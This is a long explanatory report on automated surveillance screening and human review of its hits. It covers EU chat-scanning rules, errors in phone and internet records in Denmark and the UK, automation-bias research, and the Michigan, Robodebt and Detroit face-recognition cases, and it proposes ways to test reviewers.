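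On 9 July Parliament voted for a more limited version, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Two weeks later, EU governments adopted a temporary regime that excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) also reported the exemption for encrypted services. The new rules run until 8 April 2028, while negotiations on a permanent law continue, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

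The 2021 regulation explicitly required human confirmation before a company reported an image to the police or a child protection organisation, unless the image had already been identified as abuse material. Reports of grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes, always needed confirmation. If the renewed exemption keeps this rule, it is clearer than Article L. 851-3, which does not mention checking individual hits.

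The distinction between known and new images follows from how the programs work. To find known images, a program calculates a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with fingerprints of confirmed abuse material. To find new ones, another program estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse. If a father sends a doctor a photo of his daughter's rash, the second program might flag it, but a person who reads the accompanying message could see why he took it.

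Fingerprint matches are more reliable, but they can still be wrong, for instance if someone has added a harmless family photo to the list by mistake. Under the 2021 rule, a company could report such a match without anyone looking at the picture. The organisation or police force that received the report would then have to make the first human check. The police could not arrest the sender on the match alone, because EU law on policing bars solely automated decisions of that kind.

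Confirming these hits also invades privacy in a way that checking airline bookings doesn't. To clear the father, a stranger at a technology company has to look at an intimate photo of his child. For a grooming hit, the moderator may have to read days of conversation between two teenagers. A program with many false hits therefore exposes more innocent users' private material to moderators, even if the moderators make no mistakes.

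The most basic objection is that such scanning may be unlawful even if a human confirms the results. The German Bundestag's research briefing *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021) examined whether the limits in *La Quadrature du Net* also apply to these programs. If they did, companies could scan everyone's messages only during a serious threat to national security, and not permanently to detect crimes.

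There is a good case for applying them, since the content of messages usually reveals more than the data about them. Defenders of scanning can answer that the 2020 judgment concerned a duty the state imposed, while the exemption only permits companies to act. They can also point out that the judgment recognised a state's obligation to protect children from such crimes. But the companies can scan only because the EU has lifted a rule against it, so a court may not give much weight to the difference between permitting scanning and ordering it.

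The 2021 confirmation rule also covered only reports. After a false hit, a company could block the father's account, including his email and family photos, before anyone had confirmed the image. The regulation required companies to offer a way to complain, but the user then had to ask for the human check.

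## Errors in phone and internet records

Phone companies and internet providers keep records to connect calls, bill customers and run their networks. When an intelligence service searches these records for suspects, it uses them to work out where someone was or who was online. Anyone who re-examines a hit, as the Court of Justice requires, therefore has to ask whether the record is accurate and whether it supports the suspicion.

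*The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) distinguishes uncertainties inherent in phone records from errors that police add when they process the records. Better software can fix the processing errors but not the inherent uncertainties.

### What an accurate record leaves open

A location record usually identifies the mast that handled a call, and often the specific antenna. The phone could have been anywhere that antenna reached, which may be a few streets in a city but many kilometres in open country. Phones don't always use the nearest mast. It may be busy or blocked by a hill, and signals travel far over water, so a phone on one side of a bay can appear to be on the other. Danish investigators also looked into phones that connect to several masts at once, according to Saudi Gazette's *Danish justice system rocked by flawed phone location evidence* (2019).

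In a joint account published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, police and prosecutors listed forwarded calls, foreign numbers and manipulated calls among the sources of error in call records. If a woman forwards her calls to a colleague, for example, a record of an answered call doesn't prove that she answered it.

To trace an upload, the police ask an internet provider which customer had a certain IP address at a certain time. Providers move addresses between customers, and the time stamp may come from anywhere in the world (Jacques, 2022, *Report published on use of covert powers*). If the police get the time zone wrong, they may receive the name of whoever had the address an hour earlier.

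Many mobile providers let a large number of customers share one IP address at the same time. They can tell these customers apart only by port number, which many websites don't record. Even if the provider identifies the right account, it can name only the person who pays for the connection, and the upload may have come from a lodger or a guest.

### The Danish phone-data case

For years, Danish courts heard cases in which phone records had missing or altered entries. *Afrapportering april 2021* (Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, 2021), the final report of an independent control group led by a High Court judge, describes how this happened. Phone companies sent raw files to a central police unit, which converted them into a format that investigators, lawyers and judges could read.

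The unit had added a timer to its software to speed up results, but the timer sometimes sent a file before the conversion had finished. An update also made the program skip sections of files. If a phone made five calls in an hour, the converted file might show four, according to Irish Legal News' *Denmark*. For a time the program also mistranslated the coordinates of phone masts, which put real connections in the wrong place.

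Local police had long reported discrepancies to the unit, which mostly attributed them to temporary technical problems or users' mistakes. The unit had no written rules for quality control. In October 2019 Rigspolitiet, the national police, acknowledged that investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges had been unaware of the errors for years.

In June 2019, prosecutors and police told lawyers' organisations about the missing data. On 18 August, after errors had also turned up in the phone companies' raw files, the Director of Public Prosecutions suspended the use of phone records in court for two months. Some trials were delayed, and about 30 people were released from pre-trial detention, according to EDRi. Irish Legal News put the number at 32 and called them prisoners, but they were awaiting trial, and their release doesn't show that they were innocent.

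The review covered about 10,000 cases. A computer comparison found errors in 1,939 of roughly 38,000 data requests (5%), across 869 cases. A task force then examined about 5,000 closed cases in which the defendant had denied guilt and received a prison sentence. It found no grounds for reopening or appealing any of them, according to *Opsamling på tematilsyn om teledata* (2021), a summary by the Director of Public Prosecutions (Rigsadvokaten). By October 2020 local police had also reassessed 840 unsolved cases of serious violent crime and found no grounds to charge anyone.

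The control group checked more than 150 cases itself and concluded that the review had found no case in which the errors could have affected the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with a case in its own report, one of 13 that convicted people had taken to the court that decides on reopening. The task force found errors in that case that could have mattered, but judged that they did not meet the legal conditions for reopening, and the court shelved the case. The review was also incomplete, because in February 2021 the Ministry of Justice limited it to the groups of cases the task force had prioritized.

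The many faulty files led to no known wrongful conviction, probably because a criminal court usually has other evidence, so one missing call rarely decides a case. But automated screening flags people before anyone has gathered other evidence. If the missing call would have broken the suspicious pattern, an innocent person may be flagged only because of the software.

In July 2019 the Director of Public Prosecutions warned prosecutors to be very careful about treating a missing record as proof that no call took place. The consultancy Deloitte, whose findings appear in Justitsministeriet's *Undersøgelse af Rigspolitiets håndtering af historiske teledata* (2019), judged the police systems wholly inadequate and recommended that outsiders validate converted data. It also wrote a note on known sources of error for anyone who uses phone records as evidence.

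When another error in location data was discovered, prosecutors ordered no general review of the affected cases, because that note's warnings had been available to the courts that decided them. They had defence lawyers informed instead, according to a document published by Folketinget. A convicted person therefore depends on having a lawyer who knows what to look for.

### Wrong addresses in the United Kingdom

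The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees surveillance by British police and intelligence agencies, publishes accounts of individual errors. IPCO calls an error serious if it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned.

Many of the worst cases began with an internet address. One investigation in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* concerned someone who had shared images of child abuse. The specialist who requested the customer's details selected 2019 instead of 2018 for the time stamp, and the police obtained a warrant and arrested an innocent customer. IPCO also reported a case from 2018 in which a company returned data for a username that contained an extra space. Nobody noticed, and an innocent person was arrested.

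An officer who looks at such a result sees a real name and address from a real provider. In its report on 2017, IPCO observed that the authorities often considered that the data might be wrong only after they had searched the seized devices, which could take a long time, and found nothing. The commissioner warned in Computer Weekly's *Innocent people arrested following surveillance blunders, IPCO reveals* that, in the meantime, social services may take children into care and employers may suspend the suspect. In 2017 the police wrongly arrested 19 people and visited the homes or workplaces of 10 others.

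In *The other side of communications data* (2014), a blog post last updated in November 2026, Smith counts 89 arrests, accusations, searches and similar measures since 2008 that resulted from errors. The annual number peaked at 21 in 2017 and had fallen to four by 2019. Smith suggests that a national strategy to reduce errors may have helped. Under this strategy, colleagues check each other's work when they trace an internet address. In 2020, four errors caused significant harm, all in cases where the police had to identify the customer behind an address. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* records two serious errors in 2023, one of which led to a wrongful arrest.

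In 2025, the latest year with figures, authorities issued 346,998 authorisations for communications data and IPCO recorded four serious errors, which may include errors under other powers (EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026)). Smith puts the overall error rate at about 0.46% and notes that arrests and similar measures rose above the level of the previous four years.

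IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* lists 1,730 errors, or 0.50% of authorisations. Most did no harm because someone noticed them early. Wrong phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers accounted for 726, and wrong times or dates for 470. The specialists who obtain the data made 805, almost half, so adding a person to the process can also add mistakes.

IPCO investigated nine of these errors as potentially serious and decided that none was serious. In four of the nine, the police went to the wrong address. Officers investigating child grooming questioned one household because the internet address they had received was cut short. The operator had pointed this out in a declaration attached to the data. In another case, a member of police staff trying to find a caller in distress chose the wrong time zone.

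The count of serious errors leaves out mistakes by phone and internet companies, because the law lets the commissioner find a serious error only when a public authority made it. Early in 2024, a fault in one operator's system for retrieving records affected every police force to some degree. IPCO found no sign that the fault had harmed anyone, but it would not have counted as a serious error even if it had.

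Most of the British errors arose in targeted requests, not in mass screening. The police were already investigating a crime or looking for a missing person, and they asked about a particular number or address. The 0.5% error rate therefore can't be used as the false-hit rate in the base-rate calculation.

The British cases show how the underlying data can be wrong. A program that reads files directly won't mistype a digit, but it could apply the wrong time zone to every record from one company. Its mistakes may also be harder to discover. The police learned of several errors by going to the wrong address, which doesn't happen when a service tracks a phone in secret.

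One recent case is closer to automated screening. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, uses communications data for what it calls target discovery, which means finding people it doesn't yet know about. Citing IPCO's account of 2025, Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that target discovery wrongly linked a small number of people to terrorism. Officers stopped five people at ports or airports, detained them, copied the contents of their devices and took their biometrics.

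The cause was an unusual internet application that made the method unreliable without GCHQ knowing. IPCO didn't explain how, but Martin suggests that the application may have routed traffic through other users' devices, making innocent people seem to be in contact with a suspect. If so, the conclusion could have been wrong even if every record was accurate. IPCO said GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. That may be true of the first misidentification, but the possibility of unforeseen errors is also a reason to look for evidence from outside the communications data before stopping anyone.

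### Checking a location hit

In this invented case, someone flies a drone over a naval depot in Toulon on three nights in July, each time between 01:30 and 04:30. A program searches for phones that were nearby on all three nights and flags one. The analyst sees a map with three dots beside the depot, then asks for the phone company's raw file:

| Night | On the analyst's map | In the raw file |
|---|---|---|
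| 8 July | 02:10, depot mast | 02:10 UTC, depot mast |
| 8 July | Nothing | 02:25 UTC, mast beyond the hospital |
| 11 July | 02:50, depot mast | 02:50 UTC, depot mast |
| 15 July | 01:55, depot mast | 01:55 UTC, mast 12 km inland |

The analyst first counts the rows. The raw file has four but the map has only three dots, so the conversion lost a connection. The analyst then compares the masts and finds that the software gave the inland one the wrong coordinates, and that the phone was nowhere near the depot on 15 July.

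The times also need correcting, because the company records them in UTC, which is two hours behind French summer time. The corrected times are 04:10 on 8 July, which is still during the flight, and 04:50 on 11 July, after the drone had gone. The analyst should also search the rest of the file again using corrected times, because this could find connections that the program missed and strengthen the hit.

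The next check is the coverage of the depot mast, whose antenna also reaches a hospital and a stretch of coast road, according to the company's map. In the lost connection, fifteen minutes later, the phone used a mast on the far side of the hospital, as a phone lying in a hospital locker might do if both masts reach it. If the antenna's direction is in doubt, someone can inspect it on site, as a Danish phone company was asked to do after a query from a local police force.

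The analyst only now needs to know who had the phone, and in France must get a separate authorisation to find out. The contract is in the name of Hélène Morel, who is 71, but her son Luc, a nurse at the hospital, uses the phone.

The last check needs a source that doesn't depend on the phone company, because more of the company's records could repeat the same faults. The hospital's door log would show whether Mr Morel was at work, but asking about him alone could make his employer suspicious, so the analyst asks for the whole night shift's entries. They show that he came in at 20:50 and left at 07:10, and the analyst closes the case.

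A reviewer with only the map could not have found these errors, because the lost connection left no visible gap and the dot for the inland mast looked like the other two. A second reviewer would have seen the same three dots, and running the same software again might have reproduced them. Any correction has to start from the original data. When a conversion fault left out phone data in a Danish murder investigation, the police could recover it because they had kept all the raw files, according to a ministerial answer published by Folketinget.

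## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The Court of Justice accepted the screening of airline passengers largely because a person checks each hit, but it cited no evidence that people do this well. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1990s, first with pilots and later with doctors, recruiters and people who compare faces. The results of these studies depend heavily on how often the computer is right and what else the reviewer can see.

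### Following the computer against the evidence

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, and half of them had a computer that alerted them when a gauge or the map required a response. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong but the instruments never were. Across 100 events, the computer failed to flag six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

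Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the computer was usually right. An aid can therefore reduce total mistakes and still cause some that people wouldn't have made alone.

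An officer who approves the false hit on Ms Ferreira is in effect following a wrong instruction. The unannounced events correspond to wanted passengers who produce no hit, and an officer who reviews only hits never sees their cases.

Professional pilots did no better in another simulation, according to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. The pilots wrote afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. Reviewers of screening results may likewise fail to follow guidance they know.

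Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events and followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone, so the AI Act's two-person rule may not catch more errors than a single reviewer would. Training about automation bias made people follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events.

Radiologists show the same tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

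Other researchers have found a much weaker effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on a task outside their job. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 college applications, in which admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chances.

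Effort also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If an officer can approve a hit with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, the software encourages approval. Both decisions should take about the same effort.

### Comparing faces

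Some checks are hard even when the computer gives no advice. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge whether pairs of high-quality photographs that commercial face-recognition programs had scored as similar showed the same person. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches from a lenient setting and 21% of those from a strict one, and rejected a third of the genuine matches.

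A strict setting removes the easy false matches and leaves the reviewer with the lookalikes. It still protects innocent people better overall. In this study, the strict setting produced about a hundredth as many false matches as the lenient one, so even though reviewers caught a smaller share of them, roughly a fortieth as many would get past both the system and the reviewer. But an authority that tested its reviewers before tightening the setting would overestimate how well they work afterwards.

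At the strict setting, the volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one program as from another, although the programs were about equally accurate. The researchers expect trained examiners to do better than the volunteers, and everyone to do worse with blurred images.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three experiments with 94, 78 and 75 participants, using a program whose advice was right about 93% of the time. In the first experiment, participants did better overall with the advice than without it, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse than with no advice.

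### When most hits are wrong

Most of these tasks differ from passenger screening in how often the computer is right:

| Task | Share of the computer's outputs that were right |
|---|---|
| Flight simulator (Skitka) | 94% of instructions |
| Face pairs with advice (Kokje and colleagues) | 93% |
| Mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 70% of the last 40 suggestions |
| Face pairs without advice (Edakoth and colleagues) | 25% |
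| Airline bookings in the Canadian example | 0.6% of hits |

Passport control resembles the tasks at the top, because nearly every traveller is the person in the passport. Officers who review hits from airline bookings, by contrast, soon learn that nearly every hit is wrong.

People tend to make more mistakes about whichever answer is rarer. *You shall not pass* reports this for checks of identity photos, both when a fifth of the pairs were mismatches and when a fifth were matches. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which participants missed almost half the mismatches when these made up 10% of pairs, but only a quarter when they made up 50%. Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect of rarity, but participants in their most extreme condition saw only two mismatches each,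 so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

If the effect carries over to airline bookings, an officer is more likely to dismiss a wanted person than to approve the hit on Ms Ferreira. Research on drivers gives this some support. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers responded less to systems with many false alarms, though other studies found no difference.

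Reviewers can reject most hits and still miss errors. The German police reviewers who removed 99.6% of their database hits kept 396 that concerned the wrong passenger.

Automation bias is probably a greater danger later in the process. A border officer who receives a case from a passenger information unit knows that a colleague has already reviewed it, and cases at this stage are correct more often. If the officer treats that review as final, nobody corrects the mistakes the colleague missed.

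### Reviewers and discrimination

The CJEU also expects reviewers to prevent discriminatory results. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals do this when they hire and lend. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first measured how well 528 people in Italy and Germany did sums and how much borrowed money they chose to pay back. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people.

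About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from an AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest used an AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told those using an AI which type they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when deciding alone and men when using the discriminatory AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

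Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, calls this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

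This task has little in common with a search for rare targets, because every pair contained someone to choose. But the results suggest that an authority shouldn't count every override as a correction, and that warning reviewers that a program is biased may not be enough to make them compensate for the bias.

### Michigan and Robodebt

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The state later acknowledged that 93% of the findings no person had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. An agency that treats automated flags as decisions can easily reach such an error rate when most claimants are honest.

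The state seized wages and tax refunds from people it had wrongly accused, as its attorney general's office acknowledged in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Gorchow (2021), in *Federal Windfall Not Jumpstarting Settlement Talks In Unemployment Case*, puts their number at almost 40,000. A class action that began in 2015 ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. A check before the accusation could have spared many of them the harm and the long wait for a remedy.

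In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a human check of the computer's work would not have been enough. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and claimed money back if the average was higher than the reported amount.

If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and claimed benefits for the other six, averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no job. An officer who repeated the calculation would have confirmed a debt that didn't exist. BTW Media notes that staff were more involved in some versions of the scheme than in others, but only evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight could have corrected the mistake.

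The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that in November 2019 the government announced it would no longer raise debts based "solely" on averaged income. The commission's 2023 report found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken social security law, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion and reported that the inquiry had linked the scheme to several suicides.

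### A face match in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, even though a human examiner had checked the face-recognition match. The search had returned 243 candidates, and the examiner, from the Michigan State Police, chose the one ranked ninth, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

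A facial recognition search can return the most similar faces in a database even if the culprit isn't in it. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 online volunteers to compare a suspect's photograph with three lookalikes, none of them the culprit. About 74% picked one of the three. Randomly assigned confidence scores affected how similar the faces seemed, but not whom the volunteers picked. In a second task, they most often picked whichever man the researchers had randomly described as having a criminal record.

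Professional examiners make mistakes too. Australian government examiners made more false identifications and found fewer of the right people when researchers gave them longer lists of candidates.

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025) defends face recognition by arguing that police are supposed to use it only to support an ordinary investigation. Detroit made this a binding rule in June 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

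The rule on line-ups is important because the program has already selected someone who resembles the culprit, and a witness may choose that person because of the same resemblance. That choice then looks like independent evidence but mostly repeats the match. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which its police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

### Green's objection and the replies

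Green (2021), a technology policy scholar, argues that people are mostly unable to do what rules on human oversight require. Green adds that these rules can make matters worse by making a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The agency could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process.

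The *Ligue des droits humains* judgment, which relied on human review without evidence that it worked, is open to this criticism.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county where teams of social workers have only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could consult a program's risk score for a random selection of the reported families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in those cases, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

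The social workers did not follow the score mechanically, and the researchers estimate that the workers did better with it than the program would have alone. The workers knew about the current allegation, while the program used only past records. They also discussed each case in groups of about five. But they investigated about 30% of reports, so they weren't looking for one target among thousands of innocent people.

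Giving reviewers enough time is difficult. Green pointed out that reviewers of banned Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A passenger information unit could reduce the pressure by hiring staff or narrowing its criteria, but it has little reason to do either if nobody measures the quality of its reviews.

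Reviewers' authority to overrule the computer matters only if they feel able to use it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An officer who is allowed to dismiss hits may rarely do so if superiors complain each time.

A sense of personal responsibility may help reviewers catch errors, though managers can't simply create it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the computer more often and made fewer mistakes. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly.

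In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails. This is close to Green's demand for evidence. The disagreement is mainly about how often reviewers would pass such tests, and European law on passenger screening doesn't expressly require anyone to measure this.

### If the program is the better judge

In some tasks, adding a person now makes the result worse. Mueller and colleagues used a face-recognition program that judged all 160 pairs correctly. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests, but every participant rejected some of its correct answers and so scored lower than the program. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone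 scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, and newer models are stronger.

A reviewer who is no more accurate than the program can still reduce false hits, because the reviewer only has to tell some of the true hits from the false ones among the program's selections. If officers were as good as the volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, they would reduce the number of false hits for every true hit in the Canadian example from about 175 to between 22 and 55. They would also wrongly dismiss a third of the true hits. The improvement would be smaller if officers and the program tended to make the same mistakes.

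A second program could also lower the error rate, perhaps by more. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Programs with different weaknesses can therefore check each other. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and an authority would need to know how common they are before it let a second program clear or confirm hits.

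All seven errors that the systems missed were deletions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes. By contrast, doctors in a study it cites caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. In screening, the file may omit the decisive fact, such as a lost phone connection or the withdrawal of an arrest warrant.

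Re-examination can also bring in information that the first program lacked. A second program could do some of this by fetching a date of birth or, if it could send messages, requesting a hospital's door log. If it only analysed the same booking again, it would lack the same information.

Human review can make someone answerable for a decision, which a program can't do. Michigan and Australia paid compensation for what their systems did, but no official had to give reasons for each accusation before it went out. A supervisor or judge can question a named officer, and the officer can refuse to sign. *Better together*, a defence of human oversight, counts accountability and empathy as part of fairness. But if the officer has no time or power to disagree, the signature mainly provides someone to blame.

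The EU's duty of human review prevents an authority from replacing the officer with a second program, but the authority could use one to filter hits before the officer reviews them. This would spare many innocent passengers from having an official read their booking. The remaining hits would be harder to judge and more often right, so officers would probably trust them more. The authority would have to test its officers again on the new mix.

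### Measuring a reviewer

The easiest measure to collect is the overturn rate, the share of hits that a reviewer rejects. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses it to judge whether human oversight is nominal. If most hits are false, a rate of zero like Ms Duarte's is strong evidence that the reviewer is missing errors, but a high rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful.

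Suppose 100 of 1,000 hits are true. A perfect reviewer rejects the 900 false hits. A reviewer who rejects 900 hits at random has the same overturn rate, but upholds the hits on about 90 innocent people and only about 10 targets.

Planted hits would reveal the second reviewer's errors, because the auditor knows the right answers. Many airports use this method for baggage checks. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that their software adds images of weapons and bombs to X-ray pictures of real luggage. Staff get regular feedback, and managers can measure how many threats the staff find.

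A passenger information unit could add invented bookings to its officers' queue in the same way. If an officer cleared 95 out of 100 planted false hits, the officer's long-run clearance rate for false hits would probably be between 89% and 98%. That is precise enough to distinguish this officer from one who clears 80%. The unit should also plant true hits, to find out how many targets officers dismiss and to keep officers used to seeing targets.

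The invented bookings have to be as difficult as real ones, or the scores will be too high. They must also contain the details that a careful officer would need to reach the right answer. If an officer approves an invented booking, the unit must remove it before it reaches the police.

Blind second review uses actual cases, so it avoids the problem of realism. A second officer assesses a hit without seeing the first decision, and an auditor looks into any disagreement. This can reveal unclear guidance or officers who treat similar passengers differently. But both officers can make the same mistake if they see the same faulty data, such as the phone map in the Toulon example.

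The sample should include dismissed hits as well as approved ones. The police may eventually discover that an approved hit was wrong, but when an officer dismisses a correct hit, the passenger leaves the airport and nobody has a reason to reopen the file.
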